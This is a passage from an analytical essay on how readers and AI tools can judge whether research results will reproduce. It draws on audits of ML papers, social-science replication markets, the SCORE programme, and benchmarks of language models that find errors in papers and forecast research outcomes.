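The cost of rerunning experiments explains part of the rest. SAI estimated that a complete rerun of one oral paper would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google's public prices. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. A large part of the apparent failure came from experiments that SAI hadn't finished. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI left out the experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early or didn't have the hardware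 for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, depending on the minimum number of claims a paper needed to be counted.

In the remaining failures, some code wouldn't run, some files or instructions were missing, and some results didn't match the paper. Only the mismatches are evidence against a claim, and the RECLAIM benchmark showed that even these can come from a random seed or an error by the agent. SAI's figures are best read as the chance that an agent can confirm an oral paper's claims from what the authors released. The share of claims that are true must be higher, unless many confirmations were mistaken, but the audit can't show how much higher.

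Without rerunning any experiments, a patient reader could have found two of the problems that SAI reported. The main advantage one paper claimed for its method was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. A reader could have found this by counting parameters in the released file. The authors may have uploaded the wrong version, but a reader would be right to ask them before believing the claim about efficiency. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table. Searching the code for the judge's name would have shown that it was missing.

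### Prestige as a sign

Eight orals passed the 80% line in SAI's audit, but the audit can't show whether an oral presentation is a good sign, a bad sign or no sign at all, because SAI ran no comparison group of ordinary ICML papers. Suppose that 8% of orals pass. If only 4% of ordinary papers would pass the same test, an oral is twice as likely to pass, and prestige is a useful sign. If 12% would pass, prestige is a mild warning.

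The contest's totals can't supply the missing comparison. Its share of fully reproduced papers was 12%, against SAI's 8%, but contest papers had about three logbooks each on average, written by participants who had chosen those papers, and agents could substitute another model. A fair comparison would give the same agent the same budget for a random sample of orals and a random sample of other accepted papers, matched by subject and the amount of computing required. The matching matters because an experiment that needs more computing is more likely to go unfinished, whether or not its result is right.

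An effect in either direction is plausible. Reviewers may recognize careful work, but they also tend to reward large and surprising gains, and the largest gains in a batch of noisy results are the most likely to be partly due to luck. Raff found no detectable association between a paper's venue and his success in reimplementing it, but he compared venues, not orals with other papers at the same conference.

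Of the 168 orals, 104 (62%) had released code, while Iversen and colleagues could retrieve code for 87% of their random sample from NeurIPS 2025. (It isn't clear how SAI completed 105 reproductions when only 104 orals had released code.) The conferences and the searches differed, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the most admired papers are the easiest to check.

Individual scandals are even weaker evidence. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues list celebrated papers that other researchers have publicly contested. One of them, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022, argued that condensing a dataset into a smaller one protects privacy. Such cases show that an award doesn't guarantee a sound result. They would be common even if prizes went to the soundest work, because people read prize-winning papers more closely than others and have more to gain from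 refuting them. Until someone runs the comparison, the reasonable likelihood ratio for an oral presentation is close to 1.

### Fifty findings, 20 models

A correct result can still mislead a reader two years later, because people no longer use the models it describes. Queen and Zou retested 50 findings about language models on 20 models and sorted the findings by what had happened to each.

| Outcome | Findings | Share |
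|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Only 11 of the 50 findings (22%) were as strong as before or stronger, and 44% had expired. The sample is small, so even if the 50 are typical of the literature, the 95% interval is about 13% to 35% for the first figure and 31% to 58% for the second. Even if the true share of findings that hold in full were 35%, a reader who assumes that an older finding applies in full to a current model would usually be wrong.

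The 44% may include papers that were right about the models they tested, so it isn't the share of papers that were wrong. Suppose a paper reported in 2023 that language models fail at a certain kind of puzzle, and current models solve it easily. The finding may have been correct for the models available at the time. To tell whether it was, someone has to retest the original model.

| Original model | Current models | Most likely explanation |
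|---|---|---|
| Effect appears | Effect appears | The claim still holds |
| Effect appears | No effect | The claim was true and has expired |
| No effect | No effect | The claim was probably wrong from the start |
| No longer available | No effect | Either of the last two |

Whether a lost effect was ever real matters a lot for judging the authors, their methods or the field, but hardly at all for someone who wants to use the finding today, since the effect is gone either way. If most of the lost effects were real when they were first reported, better statistics and more seeds wouldn't have prevented the failed retests.

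### When the original model is gone

The problem in the last row of the table is becoming common. Four of the ICML orals that SAI examined relied on models that were offline only weeks after the conference. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) lists 83 biomedical papers that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company had scheduled for retirement on 20 October 2026. That date is on average 322 days after the papers appeared, so a critic who tried to retest one a year after publication would typically have been too late.

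*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is unusual because it examines its own results. The study had asked language models to describe the structure of prompts, and it later checked which of those models still answered. By 17 August 2026, ten of the 15 models it named could no longer be queried, including four of the eight in its main table. Anyone with suitable hardware can still run one of the ten, Gemma 3 12B, because Google has released its weights, but a retired commercial model is unavailable to anyone outside the company that made it.

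The same study also shows that age isn't the only reason claims fail. It re-examined seven of its own claims and assumptions, and only one was still strongly supported. It found all of the failures without new data. The original data had never supported those claims well enough, and a careful reader with access to the files could have discovered this on the day of publication.

### What the age of the tested model reveals

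The name of the tested model is among the easiest signs to check, and it is often an old model because journals publish slowly. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) mentions published studies of models such as Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were outdated by the time the studies appeared. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a new system can outperform or invalidate a result within a week of publication. A paper that reports the best score on a benchmark is still correct after a new system beats that score, but a claim that no model can pass the benchmark becomes false once one does.

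Age matters more for general claims than for specific ones. Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5 had memorized many questions from MATH-500, and no later model can make that false, because the claim is about Qwen2.5. But any new model could contradict a claim about language models in general. Emergent misalignment is a claim of this kind. The original experiment used GPT-4o, and the evidence that the claim still holds comes from later results on newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-27B.

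When a paper tests several generations of one model family, readers can look for a trend. If an effect shrinks with each generation and is barely visible in the newest model, it will probably be gone from models released after the paper. If it is steady or growing, the age of the models matters much less. When a paper tests only one old model, readers have to rely on the base rate. The 50 retested findings suggest starting from a chance of about one in five that the effect is still there at full strength.

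## Forecasting replication from the paper alone: evidence from the social sciences

A reader can use a base rate such as one in five to judge what to expect of a typical paper, but not to identify which papers are better than typical. To test whether readers can identify those papers, researchers must record readers' forecasts before running the replications. Machine learning has few tests of this kind. Raff, for example, rated the readability of his 255 papers while trying to implement them, so his ratings were not advance forecasts.

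Psychologists and economists have run such tests since 2012. A replication team picks one finding from a paper, recruits new participants and decides in advance what will count as success, usually a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Forecasters can read the paper and the replication plan before anyone knows the result.

### Betting on 103 replications

In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% should buy at any price below 0.70, so the final price serves as the group's forecast. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled data from four projects that surveyed researchers and then had them trade in such markets. In the table, a forecast counts as right if it was on the correct side of 50%.

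| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues, 2015) | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 | 68 |

The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Predicting that every finding would fail to replicate would have been right 51% of the time. The traders were also too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated.

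Market prices were much more reliable when they indicated that a finding would fail to replicate than when they indicated that it would succeed. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, three replicated. Of the 72 priced above 0.50, 47 did. A price below 0.50 therefore has a likelihood ratio of (3/50) / (28/53) ≈ 0.11, which cuts the odds of replication to about a ninth, while a price above 0.50 only doubles them. Some of the unexpected failures may have been real effects that the replications missed, since two of the projects had limited power (the chance of detecting a real effect).

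It is unclear how much expertise these forecasts need. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% when told how strong the original evidence was. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2025) compared beginners with more experienced forecasters on preprints and found no significant difference in accuracy.

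### What a p-value of 0.05 predicts

The strength of the original evidence alone predicts replication fairly well. Gordon and colleagues report that about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28% of the rest (16 of 57). A reader who predicted success only when the p-value was 0.005 or less would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, 34 that replicated and 41 that did not. The prediction markets, which ran for two weeks with real money, were also right about 75.

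The reason is easiest to see with *z*, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A result reaches the usual 5% threshold when *z* is 1.96. If a replication has the same number of participants, its own *z* will scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so

chance of a significant replication = 1 − Φ(1.96 − true *z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Suppose the original result only just reached significance and the true effect is exactly as large as the estimate. The true *z* is then 1.96, the formula gives 1 − Φ(0), and the replication succeeds half the time. It's a coin flip even though the effect is real and nobody made a mistake.

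| Original p-value | True effect | Replication | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Half the estimate | Same size | 16% |
| 0.05 | Equal to the estimate | Same size | 50% |
| 0.05 | Equal to the estimate | Twice the participants | 79% |
| 0.005 | Equal to the estimate | Same size | 80% |

The first row is often closer to the truth than the second, because results that barely reach significance often got there partly by luck. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimated how true effects are distributed in three fields and averaged the formula over those distributions. A finding with a p-value of 0.05 had a 10% to 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size. In experimental economics, the best of the three fields, the chance was 40% at a p-value of 0.01 and reached 80% only at p-values below 0.00006. These forecasts had a lower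 average squared error than those of the prediction markets.

Publication bias doesn't change the estimates if journals select results only by p-value. When journals reject most results with p-values above 0.05, readers see too many below it. But such journals treat all findings with a p-value of 0.04 alike, so the mixture of real and illusory effects among them stays the same. This assumes that each study's estimate is an unbiased draw around the true effect, which fails when researchers try several analyses and report the best one.

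A failed replication is weaker evidence against a finding than it looks. For an economics finding with an original p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% probability that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication lowers that probability to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because a replication with the same sample size would probably fail even if the effect were real.

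### Adding other features of the paper

A model with more information might do better than the p-value alone. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a random forest on 131 replications. It was right on about 70% of studies held out from training, compared with 57% for predicting failure every time. They then registered forecasts for the 21 findings from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had replicated them. The model was right on 15 of the 21 (71%), and the market on 18.

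The strongest predictors were the original study's p-value, its effect size and its power calculated from that effect, which largely contain the same information. A model with only the p-value and effect size was somewhat less accurate than the full one. Beyond these, the most useful thing for a reader to know is whether the finding is an interaction, meaning an effect that depends on a second variable, such as a treatment that works only for women. Eight of 41 interactions replicated (20%), compared with 48 of the other 90 findings (53%). Altmejd and colleagues suspect that some interactions come from researchers who didn't find the general effect they hoped for, then found an effect in part of their data. Interactions also need larger samples, so some replications may have failed because they were too small.

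No forecaster can reach 100% accuracy on this task, because some replications of real effects fail by chance. If every effect were real and every replication had 90% power, one in ten would fail, and even someone who knew the truth about every effect would be right only 90% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is about halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and that 90% maximum.

### SCORE, where people did better than machines

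DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a much larger test. Its SCORE programme sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Teams tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The effects they found were on average less than half the original size. The 49% figure uses the usual test of significance to define success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

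*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared forecasts from two groups of people with the results of 37 replications. One group used markets and surveys, and the other used structured group discussion. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two papers. The announcement's figures of 76% and 78% are the highest that any scoring method gave. With only 37 papers, the 95% interval for the markets' 73% is wide, roughly 57% to 85%.

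SCORE's three AI systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". The systems had few replication outcomes to learn from and were tasked with predicting the experts' assessments. They matched the overall spread of those assessments modestly well, but that evidently isn't enough to identify which claims will replicate.

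The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to the public and scored entries with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every claim scores 0.25. None of the ten teams in the first round beat 0.25. All 15 teams in the second round did, with the first round's outcomes available for training. About 78% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

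The third round took its claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams scored below 0.25. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* notes that the teams' most confident forecasts were well above the actual replication rate. The round had only 41 usable claims, so it may exaggerate the decline. But all of these results use each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they overstate the teams' accuracy. The organizers had written in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that automated forecasts would become a viable tool once they consistently scored below 0.20.

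### Software agents and 97 researchers in one market

One of SCORE's failed systems was a market populated by software agents. Its developers thought people might supply what the agents lacked, and Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested agents and people together in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. They trained the agents on 402 replication outcomes, describing each paper by 41 features such as its statistics, authors and journal. Each agent represents one training paper. If a new paper is similar enough and the price is acceptable, the agent bets on the outcome its own paper had, and it never bets on the other outcome. Profitable agents multiply during training.

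In April 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside these agents on 30 more findings, five from each of six fields, whose replication results weren't yet public. For 15 of the findings, the team also ran markets without agents.

| Market | Right on all 30 | Right on the 15 with human-only markets |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 17 | 8 |
| Agents and people | 16 | 7 |
| People only | | 9 |

The agents predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, at market prices between 0.61 and 0.76, so they were right about the 17 that did. In a public review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of them using pseudonyms, point out that beating such a market is weak evidence.

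Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives. They rely on the mean absolute error, the average gap between price and outcome, which was lower for the hybrid markets than for the agents in four of six fields. But forecasters can lower this error by exaggerating. If a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, forecasting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30. The Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw, is 0.246 for the hybrid markets and 0.249 for the agents when calculated from the published prices. Both are hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. These markets therefore didn't show a benefit from combining people and agents, though thirty findings are too few to rule out a modest one.

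### The dispute over 14,126 psychology papers

Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, trained a model to predict replicability from a paper's wording, using the text of 388 studies that others had tried to replicate. They applied it to 14,126 papers, nearly everything six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* reports that the model rated just over 40% of them as likely to replicate.

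Their case for the model is that it is accurate and can score 14,000 papers, which is too many to replicate by hand. The Institute for Policy Research's *An existential crisis for science* reports a success rate of 65% to 78%. Youyou and colleagues also removed p-values and sample sizes from the text before training and found that the model's scores still correlated with both. This suggests that a paper's wording carries information about the strength of the study.

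Kapoor and Narayanan, with Molly Crockett and two other researchers, criticized the model in a letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), and explained their objections in a blog post, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They objected that the training set was tiny and that its papers differed from the 14,000 papers in journal and subfield. Youyou and colleagues had trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another, but Kapoor and Narayanan replied that every training paper had been prominent enough for someone to try to replicate it. They also argued that the model had learned superficial correlations, which authors could exploit.

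A second letter, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023), tested the idea of a shortcut. It found 37 duplicate entries among the 388, a common source of leakage, and three papers labelled as both replicated and not replicated. The model's scores correlated with stylistic features that have no obvious bearing on replication, such as the number of nouns. Of 220 language features, 75 correlated significantly with the scores, when about 11 would by chance, though only five remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. A version of the model without the duplicates was right 70% of the time, which suggests that they had a limited effect, but Mottelson and Kontogiorgos had also retuned that version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing them.

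Forecasts that correlate with a paper's style may still be right. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, studied 299 replications and found that wording predicted the outcome even after they accounted for many other features, including the study's design and results. Perhaps people with solid results write differently. But that habit may vary by journal or subfield, so a model that is right about 388 famous studies can be wrong about the rest of the discipline. Nobody has replicated enough of the other studies to check.

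The model's errors also distort the replication rates in the census. Suppose the model is right about 70% of the papers that would replicate and 70% of those that wouldn't. If the true replication rate were 30%, the model would predict that 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42% of papers would replicate. With this accuracy, the estimated rate would always fall between 30% and 70%, whatever the true rate. So the critics seem right that the scores shouldn't guide decisions about individual papers or whole subfields, even if a paper's wording does help predict whether it will replicate.

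### When authors know what earns a good score

Brian Uzzi, one of the model's developers, suggested that scientists run their drafts through it and go back over their work if the score is bad. An author could instead rewrite sentences until the score improves. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people use it to make decisions. They think the risk is greatest where money depends on the score, and Uzzi had named funding agencies among the tool's users.

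If journals reward a sign that appears in half of sound papers and few unsound ones, researchers writing unsound papers will start adding it. When half of unsound papers have it too, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it no longer helps readers tell sound papers from unsound ones, although it looks the same on the page as before.

A sign of replicability loses its value faster when it is easy to fake. Altmejd and colleagues found that longer papers replicated less often, and any author can shorten a paper without improving the research. Avoiding interaction effects, or testing them on larger samples, would also raise a paper's score, but these changes make the research better. P-values fall somewhere in between. A stricter threshold makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. An author who runs 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value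 below 0.05, but only about a 10% chance of getting one below 0.005.

### What carries over to machine learning

Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argue that machine-learning researchers can learn from psychology's efforts to diagnose failed replications. Most machine-learning papers don't report the best predictor of replication, the p-value, but a reader can often estimate one from the spread between training runs. If a method gains three points and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points, so *z* is about 1.4. Even if the gain is exactly as large as reported, a retest of the same size would reach significance only 29% of the time. With ten runs of each method, *z* would be about 4.5 and the chance of reaching significance would be over 99%.

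That calculation accounts only for chance, which is the main problem in small psychology experiments but often not in machine learning. Leakage, contaminated benchmarks and badly tuned baselines can produce gains that are large and consistent. In the civil war forecasts, a large gain over a simple method was the best warning of leakage, even though a strong result is the best sign that a psychology experiment will replicate. A model trained on social science outcomes could therefore give some machine-learning papers high scores because of gains that should raise suspicion.

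A psychologist who wants to check a finding may need hundreds of new participants, so a forecast that is right 70% of the time can save months. But rerunning a small machine-learning experiment with released code may be quicker than organizing a prediction market. Forecasts are more valuable for papers that are expensive to replicate, such as the ICML orals that SAI estimated would cost a median of $8,900 to rerun.

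Even when rerunning a paper's code costs little, it tests less than a replication does. SCORE teams could approximately reproduce 91% of the papers that had shared both data and code, but across the programme, the different measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. Accurate forecasts of which code will run might therefore be of little use in predicting which claims hold for new data.

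Machine learning also lacks replication outcomes on which to train a forecaster. The 402 outcomes in the hybrid study came from years of coordinated replications, each with a rule for what counted as success. The ICML contest covered five times as many papers in 19 days, but its verdicts contradict each other for hundreds of claims, and a model trained on them would partly learn to predict the behaviour of the agents and the judge. A smaller collection would be more useful if researchers recorded the forecasts first, fixed the criteria for success and then replicated a random sample of papers. They should also compare any forecaster with a simple rule, since in psychology and economics a single cut-off on the p-value predicted replication as well as the prediction markets did.

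## Models that find errors and predict results

Triage requires noticing what is wrong with a paper and predicting whether its result would hold up if retested. Researchers have mostly tested AI models on these two skills separately. Models have become very good at finding some kinds of error. They can also learn to predict results, but so far they have had to learn separately for each field which results to believe.

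### From 30% to 99% of planted errors

The simplest way to test a model that finds errors is to plant errors in papers and measure its recall, the share of them it catches. In an early experiment described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors.

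In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report much higher recall. The economists needed a checker because their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than people could review. They drew up a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measured what share of these errors each model found. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

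The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose a checker reads 100 papers with one error each, finds 99 of the errors and also raises four false alarms per paper. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, is 99/499, or about 20%, so a reader has to check about five warnings to find one error.

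Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott evaluated precision by having an expert judge the findings, but they did so for an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The record recall and the precision results therefore come from different models. They also found the models' confidence scores too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers can skip human review. This is a serious weakness for triage, because readers want help with that decision.

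### Errors that nobody planted

Someone who plants an error usually changes one place in an otherwise consistent paper, and the contradiction can reveal the error. An author's own mistake may run through the whole paper because the author believed it. In the civil war forecasts, for example, the imputation error was in the code and left no contradiction in the text.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested models on 29 known, naturally occurring errors in equations or proofs from 26 retracted mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of them. Google's tool found 26 of the 29, or 89.7%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 96%.

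Half is far below what the best models achieved on CRED, but the comparison is loose, because the models and subjects differ and a flawed proof may be harder to spot than a flawed policy evaluation. The natural errors may also have been easier to detect, because people had already found them and retractions are public, so a model may have read about some of them in training. Nobody can measure recall on errors that everyone has missed, since nobody knows how many there are.

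The Google team argues that running a model once on each paper submitted to a preprint server would have caught more than half of these errors before the papers appeared. That would be true only if the submitting authors could tell the correct warnings from the false ones, which again depends on precision.

### Five mistakes in a typical AI paper

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an error checker and measured its precision on published papers. One copy of GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, and a second copy tries to remove false alarms. They ran the checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR, at less than $0.50 per paper. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

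The researchers then checked all 316 warnings for 60 of the papers by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The team had picked these papers from those with at least one potentially serious warning, so they weren't typical. Many false alarms came from the software that converted the pages to text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, and the checker then reported the formula as wrong.

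Some of the confirmed mistakes were trivial, such as a mismatch between 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, but in a paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The reviewers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning that they could change a result or its interpretation. The checker had rated 76 as substantive, including 62 of the reviewers' 86.

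To estimate recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of its own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain

4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. If the checker finds only 30% of natural mistakes, the average is about 13.

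The abstract also contains a small mistake of the kind the checker looks for. It reports that the checker can propose a correct fix for 75.8% of identified mistakes. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct, which is 75.8% of the fixes but only 65% of the mistakes.

A warning from this checker is almost useless for deciding which papers to trust, because nearly every paper gets one. Fewer papers had a warning that the checker rated as substantive (24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers), but Bianchi and colleagues didn't test whether results from those papers fail more often. They also told the checker to ignore choices of experimental design, so a paper with no warnings could still have missing controls or weak baselines, such as a poorly tuned method compared with a well-tuned one.

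### Complaints from people who tried the code

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, used naturally occurring errors that experts didn't have to plant or label. When people can't get a paper's code to work, they often post a public complaint, called an issue, on the code's GitHub page. The researchers collected 7,553 such issues about 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They gave AI agents each paper and its code, hid the issues, and asked for a ranked list of problems that a user would run into. For issues that had since been closed, the agents saw the code as it was just before someone reported the problem. The agents couldn't run the code or go online.

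Another model compared the first ten items on each list with the hidden issues. It distinguished exact matches from related ones, such as a warning about the right evaluation script but the wrong fault in it. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had these results on papers from ICLR 2026:

| | Exact match | Exact or related match |
|---|---|---|
| Reported issues found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one issue found | 59.7% | 89.7% |
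| Papers with every issue found | 34.8% | 65.6% |

The figure of roughly 90% highlighted in the abstract is the most generous of the six. The 25% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know exactly what is wrong. Memorization probably doesn't explain the results, because most of the ICLR 2026 code became public after the models' training data ended, and the agent did about as well on the ICLR 2026 papers as on those from 2022.

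Generic warnings could have matched many issues by luck. To test this, the researchers ran the agents on code whose authors had already fixed a reported problem. The agents reported the fixed problem again for at most 3.5% of papers, so they weren't just repeating warnings that fit any code. This figure ignores the other problems the agents listed, so it isn't a false alarm rate in the usual sense. AuditOwl provides better evidence that false alarms are rare, because its reviewers judged the findings directly.

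Li, Wei and colleagues also inspected 89 papers where the agent's top warning didn't match the only issue users had reported. They found concrete evidence of a plausible problem in all 89, and concluded that users hadn't reported it. Only three of these warnings concerned a mismatch between the experiment in the paper and the one in the code. Most were about documentation, missing files or software versions. Such problems make a rerun harder but don't cast much doubt on the paper's claim.

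The agents were weakest on crashes late in a run and on code that runs normally but produces the wrong number. Of these faults, a wrong number matters most for judging a result, and finding one usually requires running the code. Every paper in the collection had at least one reported issue, so the test can't show whether agents can tell good code from bad.

### Predicting which idea will win

A model needs a finished paper to find errors, but it might predict a result from the idea alone. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which would win on more benchmarks. The methods in each pair, and their scores, came from the same published paper. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested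 it on another 1,585.

The test included several precautions against memorized answers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The system could search for related papers, but only those from before that date, and the descriptions left out all results. The trained system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for the same model with the search tool but without the training.

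Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. An untrained model that scored 52% could be guessing but picking the same idea in both orders, or it could have some skill but often contradict itself. Training may therefore have improved its consistency as well as its judgement.

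The system was compared with human experts on only 45 pairs. Twenty-five language-processing researchers worked on them in groups of five, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap of seven suggests that the system is more accurate, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, the humans got 27 right.

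The strictest guard against memorization was a test on unpublished ideas that other researchers had already implemented, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference, and the system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialized ideas, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one. The system therefore seems to use shortcuts to some extent, though it is usually right even when they mislead.

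A bigger problem for triage is that the correct answers came from published tables. If authors tend to tune their own method and neglect the baseline, a model can score well by predicting which method the authors favoured. It would then be predicting what papers report, including gains that would disappear in a retest. A model for triage has to be trained on retest results instead.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on a similar task can match or beat much larger models without that training. Its data came from public leaderboards, where authors also report most of the scores themselves.

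### A reward for honest probabilities

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models to state probabilities rather than choose between two ideas. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains biological hypotheses, for example that a drug increases the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that the model doesn't see.

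They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (*p* − outcome)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it isn't. This is 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 80%, so that out of many such hypotheses, 80% turn out to be true.

| Stated probability | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average reward |
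|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Stating 100% earns slightly more than stating 80% when the hypothesis is true, but loses much more when it is false. In general, if the true chance is *q*, the average reward is

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The model controls only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, because only the honest probability gives the highest average reward. A reward based on absolute error, the measure Chakravorti's team used for its hybrid markets, would train the model to exaggerate its confidence.

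Igoe and colleagues call their trained models Ibis0. They trained two with this reward, and one of those reasons in text before answering. A third, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text, and they trained it with cross-entropy, another strictly proper scoring rule. The AUC below measures how well a model ranks true hypotheses above false ones.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC | Calibration error |
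|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every hypothesis | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.334 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

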